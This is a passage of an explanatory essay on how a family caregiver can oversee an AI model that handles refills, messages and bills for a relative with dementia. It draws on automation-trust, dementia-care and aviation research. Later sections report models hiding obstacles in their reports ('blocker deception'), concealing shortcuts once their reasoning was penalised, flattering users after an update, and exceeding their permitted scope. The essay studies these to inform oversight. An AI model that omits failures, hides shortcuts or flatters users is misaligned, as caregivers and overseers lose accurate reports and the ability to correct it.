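It is unclear why they didn't. This child's glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 15% of the time, or more than three and a half hours a day, so the parents had probably heard many genuine alarms that ended without harm. They may have expected the algorithm to solve the problem again by reducing the insulin, but it can't remove insulin that is already in the body or give the child sugar. If so, they ignored a useful alarm (disuse) because they relied too much on the algorithm (misuse).

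One seizure in 73 children over 16 weeks is weak evidence of how common such failures are. None of these studies deliberately made the system fail and measured whether parents noticed, as the laboratory experiments on complacency did with their participants. Interviews are a poor substitute because people cannot describe failures they never noticed.

Longer follow-up is somewhat reassuring. *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Children and Adolescents* reports on 80 preschool children who used another system, Omnipod 5, for a median of about 18 months. Their time in range was 57.2% before automated delivery, 68.1% in the first 13 weeks and 67.2% during the extension that followed. If parents became complacent, it did not noticeably reduce the average benefit. But the average would hardly change if a parent slept through one night of dangerous glucose levels.

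### Why Daniel's job is harder

Pumps can fail in a way that resembles Maria's wrong refill. The pump may record a dose as delivered when the tube or the needle site has failed and the insulin has not reached the child's body. Wadwa and colleagues counted 51 cases of high glucose in the automated group, most of them related to failures of this kind, and one case of ketoacidosis. (The standard-care group had eight cases of high glucose, but Wadwa and colleagues suspect that families using the new device reported problems more fully.)

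The pump's own record would not reveal the failure, but the child's glucose rises and the sensor detects it. Maria's refills have no such sensor. The parents can supervise a child who cannot report errors largely because the sensor gives them another way to detect those errors.

| | Automated insulin delivery | Maria's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of results | A glucose reading every few minutes | A list of completed actions |
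| Standard of success | 70 to 180 mg/dL for most of the day | Different for each job, and unclear for some messages |
| Scope | One drug with one purpose | Messages, refills, transport and bills |
| Testing | Clinical trials and approval for particular ages | None for this combination of jobs |
| Help for the supervisor | Clinic staff and, in trials, a 24-hour helpline | Whatever the app's maker provides |

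A reading every five minutes gives a parent about 2,000 readings a week. The readings reflect the combined effect of the algorithm, the meals and the parent's own decisions, so they are not 2,000 separate tests of the algorithm. But a parent who overrides a dose at noon can see the result by mid-afternoon, whereas Daniel's 100 entries a week show no results.

The parent and the algorithm both depend on the sensor, so a wrong reading can mislead both. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors could show glucose as low when it was not. Given such a reading, an algorithm would hold back insulin and a parent might give sugar, and either action would raise the child's glucose. A finger-prick test can expose the error. Daniel could check refills in a similar way by asking the pharmacist what the doctor has prescribed, but he would have to arrange this himself.

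An agreed target also makes the algorithm easier to judge. A parent and a doctor may disagree about the best overnight setting, but both can see whether glucose is in range. If Maria's assistant declines an invitation from her sister, there is no similar measurement for checking whether that was a mistake.

Regulators also limit who can use an insulin system. In 2021, Fuchs and Hovorka listed minimum ages of one, six and seven for different products, and Wadwa and colleagues tested one of them in children younger than its American approval then covered. Approval doesn't prevent every failure, but it means somebody has tested the device for its purpose in people like the child. Daniel's family could adapt a general assistant to handle Maria's prescriptions without such a test.

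The trials may also make supervision look easier than it is at home, because families had so much help. In KidsAP02, staff contacted parents several times in the early weeks and then monthly, and they could see the child's glucose and insulin data almost live (Kimbell, Rankin and colleagues, 2022, *Parents' views about healthcare professionals having real-time remote access*). Parents also often sought unscheduled help. Ware and colleagues recorded 178 such contacts during the automated periods, or more than two per child in 16 weeks, compared with 119 during the other periods.

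CREATE offered clinical and technical support around the clock, and its participants told Burnside and colleagues that access to a health professional was essential. Outside trials, advice on using these systems well is still based on little evidence. Lawton, Kyle and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 22 adult patients for *What training and support do people need*, note that most guidance on training reflects clinicians' opinions rather than users' experience.

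Older people with diabetes would be a closer comparison with Maria. *Insulin delivery characteristics and glycemic control in older adults* notes that many of them depend heavily on younger spouses or other caregivers to manage automated delivery. But its data came mainly from the devices, which did not systematically record the patients' cognitive condition or the help they received, so the glucose results cannot show how well caregivers supervised the system.

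## When the dependent person cannot report errors

Unlike parents who supervise an insulin pump, Daniel learns the result of what Maria's assistant did only if something happens to bring it to his attention. This affects his trust and reliance as well as how quickly he learns, because the two form a loop in Lee and See's model. People who rely on automation can observe it, what they observe changes their trust, and their trust changes how much they rely on it and how closely they watch it.

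The loop can turn a small difference between two people into a large one. If Daniel trusts the assistant slightly more than a friend does, he may use it, see it work and trust it more, while the friend never tries it and stays doubtful. Lee and See think this may explain why people's trust in the same automation varies so much.

More important for Maria, they also mention that people may check automation less often once they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing even though the automation sometimes fails.

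### The pasteurisation plant

Much of the evidence for the loop comes from plant experiments in the early 1990s. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four of them. Operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers and could take over from any of them by hand. As they worked, they rated their trust in the controllers and confidence in their own skill.

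The first experiment showed the lag in trust described earlier. According to Lee and See, trust fell after a temporary fault and then gradually recovered. When the fault was permanent, trust kept falling until operators understood it and learned to work around it.

The second experiment tested whether trust predicted how much operators used the three controllers. A time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's own bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in that use. That is a close fit for human behaviour, but trust accounts for only part of it. The biases matched operators' general attitudes towards automation, and Lee and See note that reliance also has inertia, meaning that people tend to keep doing what they were doing. The third experiment gave similar results with different faults.

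In the fourth, operators looked more often at controllers they did not trust. This supports the part of the loop where growing trust reduces checking.

In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) found that very few operators switched to automatic control when something disturbed manual control. The rest continued by hand, even when this ended in a catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual control when a fault made automatic control impossible.

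All these operators could see the state of the plant on their displays. The experiments therefore show how trust responds to visible faults, but not how it responds when most faults stay hidden.

### A model with hidden errors

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate what the loop might do in that case. The model is not Lee and See's.

Let *r* be the share of actions that the assistant gets right, and *q* the share of its errors that Daniel learns of. An error he never learns of looks like any other completed action, so he counts it as a success. The success rate he sees is therefore 1 − (1 − *r*)*q*.

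Each week, Daniel's trust (on a scale from 0 to 1) moves part of the way towards the success rate he saw. It stops moving when the two are equal, so in the long run it settles at 1 − (1 − *r*)*q*. The speed at which he learns affects only how soon it gets there. Here are three assistants over 1,000 actions each:

| Actions wrong | *q* | Errors Daniel sees | Errors he never sees | Trust settles at |
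|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 10 | 40 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.05 | 10 | 190 | 0.99 |

Daniel trusts all three assistants equally, although the last makes 20 times as many errors as the first. The list on his phone cannot help him tell which is more reliable, because he sees ten errors from each.

Resolution also falls if *q* is the same for every assistant. If Daniel learns of one error in 20, his trust settles at 0.9995 for an assistant that gets 1% of its actions wrong and at 0.99 for one that gets 20% wrong. A difference of 19 percentage points in error rate changes his trust by less than 0.01. He also notices changes more slowly. After an update, he would need about 20 weeks to learn of as many errors as he would in one week if he learned of them all.

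So far *q* has been fixed, but it will fall if Daniel checks less as his trust grows. Suppose he learns of errors only by checking, a check always finds the error, and the share of actions he checks equals his distrust (1 minus his trust). The assistant gets 20% of its actions wrong, and his trust starts at 0.80, which matches its accuracy. In the first week he checks 20 of its 100 actions and finds four errors. He had expected 20, so his trust rises. The next week he checks fewer actions and finds fewer errors.

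He will always find fewer errors than he expects, so his trust keeps rising. With the three-week time constant from the earlier example, it would change like this:

| Week | Actions checked in 100 (20% wrong) | Trust if 20% are wrong | Trust if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.910 | 0.926 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.960 | 0.972 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.992 | 0.996 |

After 12 weeks, Daniel trusts a bad assistant almost as much as a very good one, and he hardly checks either. In the long run, his trust approaches 1 at any error rate below 100%.

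### What would break the model

Daniel's trust drifts only if he counts the 80 unchecked actions as successes. If he had judged the assistant only on the 20 he checked, he would have found 20% of them wrong, and his trust would have stayed at 0.80. Judging by the checked actions alone works if he checks a random sample, but Lee and See would not expect most people to calculate so carefully. Nobody seems to have tested how caregivers count unchecked actions.

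Daniel's trust also stops drifting if he learns of some errors without checking. If he learns of 5% of errors this way, his trust in the assistant that gets 20% wrong settles at 0.99 instead of 1. If he learns of half, it settles at 0.89, which is still too high but low enough that he keeps checking about one action in nine. Even occasional complaints from Maria would therefore help, but they would have to be fairly common to bring his trust close to the right level.

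The model also gives a visible error the same weight as a success, whereas Lee and See report that trust depends most on the automation's worst behaviour. If each error Daniel sees weighed as much as ten successes, his trust in the three assistants in the first table would settle at 0.91 instead of 0.99, but it would still be the same for all three. He would be more cautious but no better at telling a good assistant from a bad one.

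Knowing how the assistant works could also lower his trust without any visible error.

Finally, the model assumes that Daniel keeps using the assistant. People who first use automation while it is unreliable trust it less even after it improves. But if the assistant makes ten errors in its first week and *q* is 0.05, there is a 60% chance that Daniel sees none of them. Hidden errors should therefore make early disuse less common and misuse more common. That prediction is also untested.

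### Errors that leave a trace

A single value of *q* hides large differences between the assistant's jobs. The double payment shows on the bank statement. Daniel could catch a refill at the old dose only by comparing the label with the doctor's current prescription, which he does not have. When the assistant turns down an invitation that Maria would have accepted, no document records what she wanted.

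Here is the earlier breakdown of Maria's week with an invented *q* for each job:

| Job | Share right | Where an error might show | *q* | Trust settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 98% | A puzzled reply | 0.3 | 0.995 |
| Refills | 87% | The doctor's records | 0.05 | 0.993 |
| Transport | 60% | A call from the clinic | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Small bills | 90% | The bank statement | 0.9 | 0.91 |

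Daniel learns of about four of the ten errors. He trusts the assistant more with refills than with bills, although it is worse at refills. His trust is functionally specific, but if he checks the jobs he trusts least, he will check taxis and bills instead of refills, even though he would have learned of many of the taxi and bill errors anyway.

Asking the pharmacist would raise *q* for refills, but for unmet wishes *q* depends on Maria or on how well someone else can tell what she wants.

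### How well caregivers read wishes, quality of life and pain

None of the studies reviewed here measures *q* for a caregiver supervising an assistant. The closest evidence comes from research comparing what caregivers think a person wants or feels with what the person reports.

Even close relatives find it hard to guess a person's wishes. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which relatives and other representatives predicted which treatments a patient would want in hypothetical medical situations. They were right 68% of the time, while random guessing on a question with two possible answers would be right 50% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment preferences with them.

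Decisions about treatment near the end of life are probably harder to predict than whether Maria would like to go out for lunch. But even a caregiver who predicts everyday choices better could do harm by correcting an assistant that is usually right. Suppose Daniel is right about Maria's wishes 80% of the time, the assistant is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 decisions, he would object to eight of the ten wrong ones and to 18 of the 90 right ones. If he reversed all 26, Maria would get what she wanted 80 times instead of 90.

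Daniel and the assistant are likely to make related mistakes, however, because he told it what Maria likes. If he wrongly believes that she is tired of the choir, the assistant will turn down choir invitations and he will approve each refusal, however carefully he checks.

Caregivers and people with dementia also disagree about the person's quality of life. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) combined 96 studies in which both rated it on the same scale, and caregivers usually gave lower ratings. Six of the studies reported a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 is poor, and their average was 0.30.

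Caregivers' ratings can depend on whose view they are asked to give. In one study, people with Alzheimer's disease gave their own quality of life an average score of 34.7. Their caregivers gave it 29.5 when asked for their own view and 32.1 when asked to answer as the person would, which halved the gap. A caregiver who asks what is good for the person may therefore judge the assistant differently from one who asks what the person would say.

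Engel and colleagues found that the gap was larger in more severe dementia. When caregivers gave their own view, the gap was 0.39 standard deviations in mild, 0.74 in moderate and 1.28 in severe dementia, though the last figure is based on only four sets of ratings.

These gaps do not prove that the caregivers are wrong. Someone with severe dementia may misunderstand the question. Caregivers also tend to compare the person with how they used to be, while people with dementia compare themselves with their peers. *Exploring self-report and proxy-report quality-of-life measures for people living with dementia* found that relatives and care-home staff also agreed poorly with each other, and could not recommend any rater as the most accurate.

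Average gaps can also hide errors that run in opposite directions. Buchholz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Health‐related Quality of Life in People living with Dementia*, compared the answers of 174 people with dementia and their caregivers to five questions about health. Only nine pairs (5%) gave identical answers to all five. Caregivers underestimated the health of people who reported no problems and overestimated the health of those who reported some, because they chose the middle answers about twice as often. If Daniel does the same, Maria's good and bad months will look more alike to him than they are.

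What caregivers can observe seems to matter a great deal. Ng, Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *Carers' interpretation of the recall period and perspective-taking*, asked 19 carers to think aloud while answering questions about someone with dementia. Most found it easy to say how well the person got around or managed daily tasks. They had to infer loneliness from signs such as how much company the person had, and one pointed out that someone can feel lonely even while chatting with another person. Daniel could observe an assistant sending Maria to the wrong clinic if he were there, but he may not be able to observe the effect on her if it gradually stops arranging visits from her friend.

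Pain is easier to recognise than loneliness, but caregivers still often misjudge it. Helvik, Temür and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review of prevalence of pain among people with dementia*, describe a British study of 488 people with mild to moderate dementia and their caregivers. The caregivers missed about one in four of the people who said they were in pain. Yet they reported pain in 59% of people overall, while only 45% reported it themselves. These percentages and the 65% rate of agreement between the two groups imply that caregivers reported pain in roughly 45% of the people who said they had none.

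False impressions like these also reduce resolution. Suppose Daniel blames the assistant for a share *f* of the actions it gets right. His trust then settles at 1 − *f* − (1 − *r*)(*q* − *f*), so the difference in his trust between two assistants is the difference in their reliability multiplied by *q* − *f*. If he judged errors as accurately as those caregivers judged pain, *q* would be about 0.77 and *f* about 0.45. His trust would then be about 0.55 for an assistant that got 1% of its actions wrong and 0.49 for one that got 20% wrong. He would distrust both and might stop using the better one.

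In practice, Daniel is more likely to miss the assistant's part in Maria's pain than to blame the assistant every time she is in pain. For him to learn of a wrong dose from her pain, someone has to be with Maria, recognise that she is unwell and connect this with the tablets. A caregiver can therefore be good at recognising pain and still learn of very few errors. If the chances of the three steps are one in two, three in four and one in five, *q*, the chance that Daniel learns of the error, is 0.075.

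Nearly all this research is also limited to people who can give their own account, because researchers test the caregiver's judgement against it. Helvik and colleagues describe a study in which 33% of people with moderate to severe dementia who lived at home could not complete any of three pain scales. A supervisor's judgement matters most for these people, but researchers cannot measure its accuracy this way.

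### What behaviour can tell a caregiver

People who cannot describe a problem may still react to it. Maria might refuse to get into the car, push the tablets away or pace the hall all evening, and Daniel could see that something was wrong without her explaining it. If such reactions are common and caregivers can read them, *q* could be much higher than her inability to report errors suggests.

*Could negative behaviors by patients with dementia be positive communication?* cites a systematic review that found strong evidence for five behavioural signs of pain in older people who could not report it: aggression, restlessness, guarding part of the body, rubbing it, and rigidity. *Pain Assessment for Individuals with Advanced Dementia in Care Homes* describes behaviour as a more reliable sign of pain in advanced dementia than what the person says.

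Relatives can also learn to observe pain systematically. *Development and preclinical testing of the critical care pain observation tool* describes a hospital checklist adapted for family members. Their scores closely matched the reference scores, though the adapted version had not yet been used with real patients. *Pain in dementia* reports that many such scales have poor or unproven reliability. Even so, pain management in nursing homes improved once staff began using any of them systematically.

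Caregivers may notice pain with a checklist that they miss when giving a general impression. Helvik and colleagues describe an Israeli study of 82 people with advanced dementia who lived at home. Family caregivers reported pain in 16% of them when asked for a general impression, but in 38% with one behavioural checklist and 51% with another. The checklists and the general question had different cut-offs, which may explain part of the gap.

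Carers can judge a problem well without a checklist when it is lasting and affects everyday life. In *Carers’ recognition of concurrent visual impairment in dementia*, carers' views of a person's eyesight agreed well with the person's own account when the dementia was mild to moderate. By the same reasoning, Daniel might notice an error the assistant repeats every week more easily than a single wrong booking.

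Many people with dementia can still report problems if someone asks. Collins, Cowley and colleagues (2026) found in *Pain and neuropsychiatric symptoms in community-dwelling people living with dementia* that 35 people with mild to moderate dementia gave consistent answers on different pain scales, some with a partner's help.

People can also regain the ability to report. In *Transitions Between Self and Proxy Completion*, Block and Roberts (2025) studied American nursing-home residents who were assessed twice on their preferences for care and activities. Among the 40,799 whose respondent changed between assessments, 46% went from answering for themselves to having relatives or staff answer for them, but 34% went the other way. So Daniel should ask Maria about the taxi even if she could not answer last month.

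Behaviour is a much weaker guide to the cause of a problem. Collins and colleagues found that the total number of behavioural symptoms was not significantly higher in people with troublesome pain. Only disinhibition, such as impulsive or rude behaviour, was clearly more common, affecting ten of the 23 people with troublesome pain and none of the other 12. Collins and colleagues accept that this difference may be due to chance. A sample of 35 is too small to rule out other links, but the findings give Daniel little reason to think he could infer a wrong dose from a bad mood.

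People with dementia also have good and bad days for no obvious reason. In *Testing the EQ-HWB-9 with seven-day versus today recall periods in dementia*, nearly all caregivers reported that the person's health fluctuated from day to day. If Maria is already restless one evening in three, another restless evening after a change of tablets will not stand out.

Caregivers may also discount what the person tells them. Some carers in Ng and colleagues' study disagreed with the person's own account of their pain or of how much control they had over their life. One woman with dementia said she could go on holiday and look after herself, and her carer had good reason to doubt it. But a caregiver who is used to correcting such statements may also dismiss a true one. If Maria says that nobody came to collect her and Daniel's phone shows a completed booking, he may trust the booking record over her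 account.

Refusal is a clearer signal because it happens at a particular moment and is directed at something specific. If Maria will not get into the car, Daniel can at least ask about the car. But she can refuse only what she knows about. If the assistant turns down her sister's invitation without Maria learning of it, she has nothing to refuse or be upset about, and her sister thinks Maria said no.

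## When the supervisor cannot see how the assistant works

Daniel discovers few of the assistant's errors, so it would help him to know in advance where it is likely to make them. He would need to understand how the assistant works to predict this, and he has almost no way to find out. But airline pilots supervise autopilots without being able to read their code, so perhaps caregivers can also supervise an assistant they cannot inspect.

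### What pilots have instead of the code

Pilots can manage without seeing the code because they have a good description of what the autopilot does. The autopilot has a limited number of named modes, such as holding an altitude or flying a heading, and a display shows which ones are active. The manual explains each mode and its limits. Pilots train for the particular type of aircraft and practise failures in a simulator. Manufacturers need a regulator's approval to change the software, so a mode normally works the same way from one month to the next.

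Even this preparation sometimes fails. An Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, and investigators thought the crew had probably selected a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. The same dial set both, depending on the mode. But because the autopilot had named modes, investigators could identify the likely confusion, and Airbus could change the display so that the two settings looked different.

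Pilots are even worse off without a description of what the system does. Boeing left a flight-control function called MCAS out of the pilots' manual for the 737 MAX. In October 2018, faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight, and it repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The crew knew as much about the code as any other pilots, but nobody had told them the aircraft could do this. Boeing then warned airlines about the behaviour, but a second 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure in March 2019, so a late description was not enough either.

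Daniel has no manual for the assistant's behaviour. He also faces three difficulties that a manual would only partly solve: the assistant accepts almost any task, its ability varies in ways he would not expect, and its maker can change it overnight.

### Open-ended tasks and uneven ability

Because an autopilot has separate modes, a pilot can trust one and be wary of another, which is called functional specificity. The cockpit display makes this easier. Maria's assistant, by contrast, has one text box for everything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, lists tasks the model can do for people, such as finding a paediatrician, hunting for an apartment and making an appointment at a motor vehicle office. A company could test and document those three tasks, but not everything a family might ask for.

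Daniel would therefore have to use the tasks he has seen to predict how the assistant will do on others. This works fairly well with people, since someone who can do research mathematics can nearly always fill in an online form. But on the same launch page, GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks on a computer. The two scores are not on a common scale, and some of the computer tasks are long, but a model's skill at mathematics is clearly a poor guide to whether it will book the right taxi.

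In 2024 Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples of people seeing a model answer one question and then predicting how it would do on another. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people became confident about questions the models got wrong.

Professionals make similar mistakes. In a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some of them a business problem chosen to be beyond the abilities of the AI model used. About 84% of the consultants working without AI got the problem right, compared with 60% to 70% of those using AI. The same model had helped consultants with other tasks that looked no easier.

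Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, argues that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to tell what its user wanted done. This is a commentator's judgement, based largely on users' reactions. If he is right, this weakness matters a great deal to Maria, who may give half an instruction and forget the rest.

### Updates without notice

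Temporal specificity requires Daniel's trust to change when the assistant does. That is hard if he doesn't know it has changed.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. It later said it had not announced the change because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 from that year whether numbers were prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, although both had the same name.

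Most updates probably make an assistant better overall, but it can still get worse at a particular task. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that its November models were at first worse at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards, and that it adjusted them in response. A family using a care app built on such a model might not know which model it was, let alone which of its abilities had declined.

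OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Because Daniel sees few errors, an app that always switched to the newest model could switch again before he had learned much about the current one.

### Explanations

Unlike a pilot, Daniel can ask the assistant why it did something and get an answer in plain English. These answers help him supervise if they make wrong actions easier to spot. If they only make every action seem more reasonable, he will approve more wrong actions along with the right ones.

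The broadest evidence on people working with AI is a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, published in 2024. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The result depended on who was better to begin with:

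| | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| Person better than AI | 0.46 standard deviations better |
| AI better than person | 0.54 standard deviations worse |

Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to these results. Neither did a statement of its confidence.

These findings are not a reason for families to leave the assistant unsupervised. People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, so Daniel may well do better with an assistant than without one. But where the assistant is better than he is, his corrections could do more harm than good. Many of the experiments also tested AI that only gave advice, on tasks with a known answer, and all of them appeared before the middle of 2023. They are weaker evidence about an agent that sends a message before anyone reads it.

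In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. When the model explained its answers, people relied on it more, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the model gave sources.

Daniel can notice a contradiction without medical knowledge. If the assistant's explanation mentions that the doctor halved a dose in May but then gives the old dose as the reason for the order, he can see that something is wrong. An explanation that is out of date but consistent gives him no such clue.

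A team led by Georgia Tech interviewed 23 older adults who lived alone and used voice assistants, and found that they trusted an assistant more when its explanations drew on past conversations, conditions in the home or their own activity. In Maria's case, the assistant might explain an order by saying that she had the same tablets last month. That would be true and easy to understand, but if her dose had changed since then, it would also be the reason the order was wrong. The interviews did not test whether people could spot an error in an explanation they liked.

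The way an assistant talks can also matter. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026) presented older adults with a voice assistant's explanations for routine reminders and emergency alerts, varying the information behind the explanation and the assistant's personality. Both affected trust and reliance, and no combination was best in every situation. People reacted differently to explanations based on the same information when the personality changed. A friendlier voice can therefore change how much Maria or Daniel relies on the assistant without giving them any new evidence that it is right.

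### Expressed confidence

An assistant could also give a confidence rating for each action. This would help Daniel decide what to check, but only if the ratings are lower for the actions the assistant gets wrong.

In a usual week, the assistant orders 15 refills for Maria and gets two wrong. If it reported 87% confidence for every refill, the figure would be correct on average but would not help Daniel find the two errors. If it reported 98% for ten refills and 65% for the other five, and both errors were among the five, Daniel could find them by checking only those five. Both sets of figures are about equally well calibrated overall, but only the second has resolution, meaning that it separates the refills more likely to be wrong from the rest.

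Even a good confidence score would probably not reveal the changed dose. If the doctor's new prescription never reaches the assistant, nothing in its records suggests that the old dose is wrong. The score could be high because the assistant had accurately copied the dose it had on record.

People also react differently to confidence figures. The Georgia Tech interviewees mostly disliked percentages. Niharika Mathur, who led the study, said that if an assistant displayed 92% confidence, they wanted to know what the figure was based on. Many supervisors should probably ask the same question. Younger people, according to Mathur, tend to rely too much on explanations that include numbers. Daniel and Maria could therefore see the same figure and draw opposite conclusions.

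Doubt expressed in words has shown more promise. In another experiment by Sunnie Kim's group, published in 2024, 404 people answered medical questions with an AI system's help. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more answers right. This is one of the few cues that have helped lay people reject wrong answers. The system must still express doubt in the right places, because Daniel would soon learn to ignore hedging if it appeared in every sentence.

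The way language models usually write tends to have the opposite effect. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its standard explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better.

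### Fluent language

Language models write as clearly about subjects they get wrong as about subjects they get right. People often take clear, well-organised writing as a sign that the writer knows the subject, which is reasonable with human experts because they usually find it hard to write fluently about something they don't understand. Yarza Navarro-Schär, in *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, notes that people tend to overestimate a system's competence when its wrong answers are coherent and resemble human reasoning.

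In a 2025 experiment, Shruthi Shekar and colleagues showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and some by a language model. Doctors had sorted the model's answers by accuracy. Participants couldn't reliably tell who had written what, and they rated even the model's low-accuracy answers about as trustworthy as the doctors' answers. Nobody's health was at stake, so some participants might have taken more care in real life. But a caregiver choosing between two well-written answers would have the same difficulty.

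Caregivers and care professionals can prefer an answer without judging it more accurate. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Informal Caregivers of Persons With Early-Stage Dementia by Large Language Models*, asked 12 of them to compare answers from ChatGPT with answers from a version the researchers had adapted for dementia care. The participants rated the adapted version as more relevant, practical and satisfying, but not as significantly more accurate or trustworthy. With so few raters, the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also did not test whether the participants could find errors.

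Daniel believes the entry "Refill ordered" mainly because it looks like the 50 entries before it. Much of what he reads is too short for eloquence to persuade him. Fluency is more of a risk in the messages the assistant sends to the family, where a gracefully worded message declining an invitation can hide the fact that Maria never declined it.

### The assistant's own reports

An assistant's report on its own work could be the most valuable substitute for inspection. For example, if the assistant could not open the clinic's letter, nobody else may know. Telling Daniel in one line would raise *q*, the share of errors he learns of, without any help from Maria.

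Recent models do not always include that line. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November, reported that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behaviour "blocker deception".

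A model that makes fewer errors but leaves more of its difficulties out of its reports can look better than it is, because the supervisor sees fewer errors and fewer warnings. In Maria's case, the assistant might fail to open the letter, order the old dose and record the refill as complete.

OpenAI also reported that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that the models can often report obstacles when told to. But a care app built on the same model would need its own instructions and tests. Daniel could ask the assistant to list everything it was unable to do, though nobody has shown that this works as well in a home as OpenAI's instructions do in Codex.

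Training can make a model's account of itself less informative. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to look for shortcuts, such as meeting the literal terms of a test without doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

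As the model discussed shortcuts less during the run, signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, according to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). If shortcuts themselves rose by that much, the model was taking about four times as many silently at the end as at the start (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2). In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

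This was a small run that produced no released model, and Google gave it as an example of why it avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Daniel would not normally see such reasoning, but the same thing could happen to the reports he does see if a company trained its assistant on customer ratings and customers rated reports of trouble lower.

There is some reason to think they would. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated academic adviser. The adviser sometimes failed to notice an invalid course, and then either the adviser or an AI tool corrected the mistake. Although everyone ended up with a valid schedule, people trusted the adviser less if they had seen a mistake, and they did not trust the AI more for catching one.

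The participants judged a human adviser in a single session, so it is a guess that caregivers would treat an assistant the same way. If they did, Daniel would lose trust in an assistant that reported "I ordered the wrong dose and cancelled it", which is the information he most needs, but not in one that made the same mistake and left it out of the list.

### The provider's reputation

If Daniel cannot judge the assistant, he may judge the company that makes it. The company's reputation can help him choose between two assistants, but it cannot help him identify which of this week's 15 refills are wrong, because all 15 come from the same company.

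On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI told users "you can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". As evidence, it cited a test of whether models exceed their permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for an earlier model tested without the safeguards used in its released version.

That is a large improvement, but a score of zero leaves some doubt. If a model failed none of 100 test cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate would pass all 100 about one time in 20. At that rate, an assistant that takes 100 actions a week would overstep three times, on average. Maria's tasks may also differ from those in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges, in a change log added six days after the card appeared, that "the absence of observed failures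 does not establish reliability across settings". A caregiver is much more likely to see the launch page than the change log.

Outside experts can have trouble checking such claims too. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had raised some of GPT-6 Astra's published scores after the launch. One coding score rose only slightly, from 57.7% to 57.9%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, had a more serious complaint. They found barely any details about an internal test of how often the model makes things up, and the system card did not even give the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside the company can do the calculation above.

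Even an accurate score for a model may not predict how well a family will do with it. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them to identify a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a group who used whatever sources they liked. Some left out important symptoms, and some did not use a correct suggestion from the model. Maria might also leave out important details when she asks for a taxi.

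### Messages in Maria's name

So far Daniel has had to decide whether the assistant's actions were right. When it writes on Maria's behalf, he may also not know what the right message would have been. Suppose it writes to her sister, "I'd rather not come for lunch on Sunday." Daniel is surprised, because Maria has always liked those lunches.

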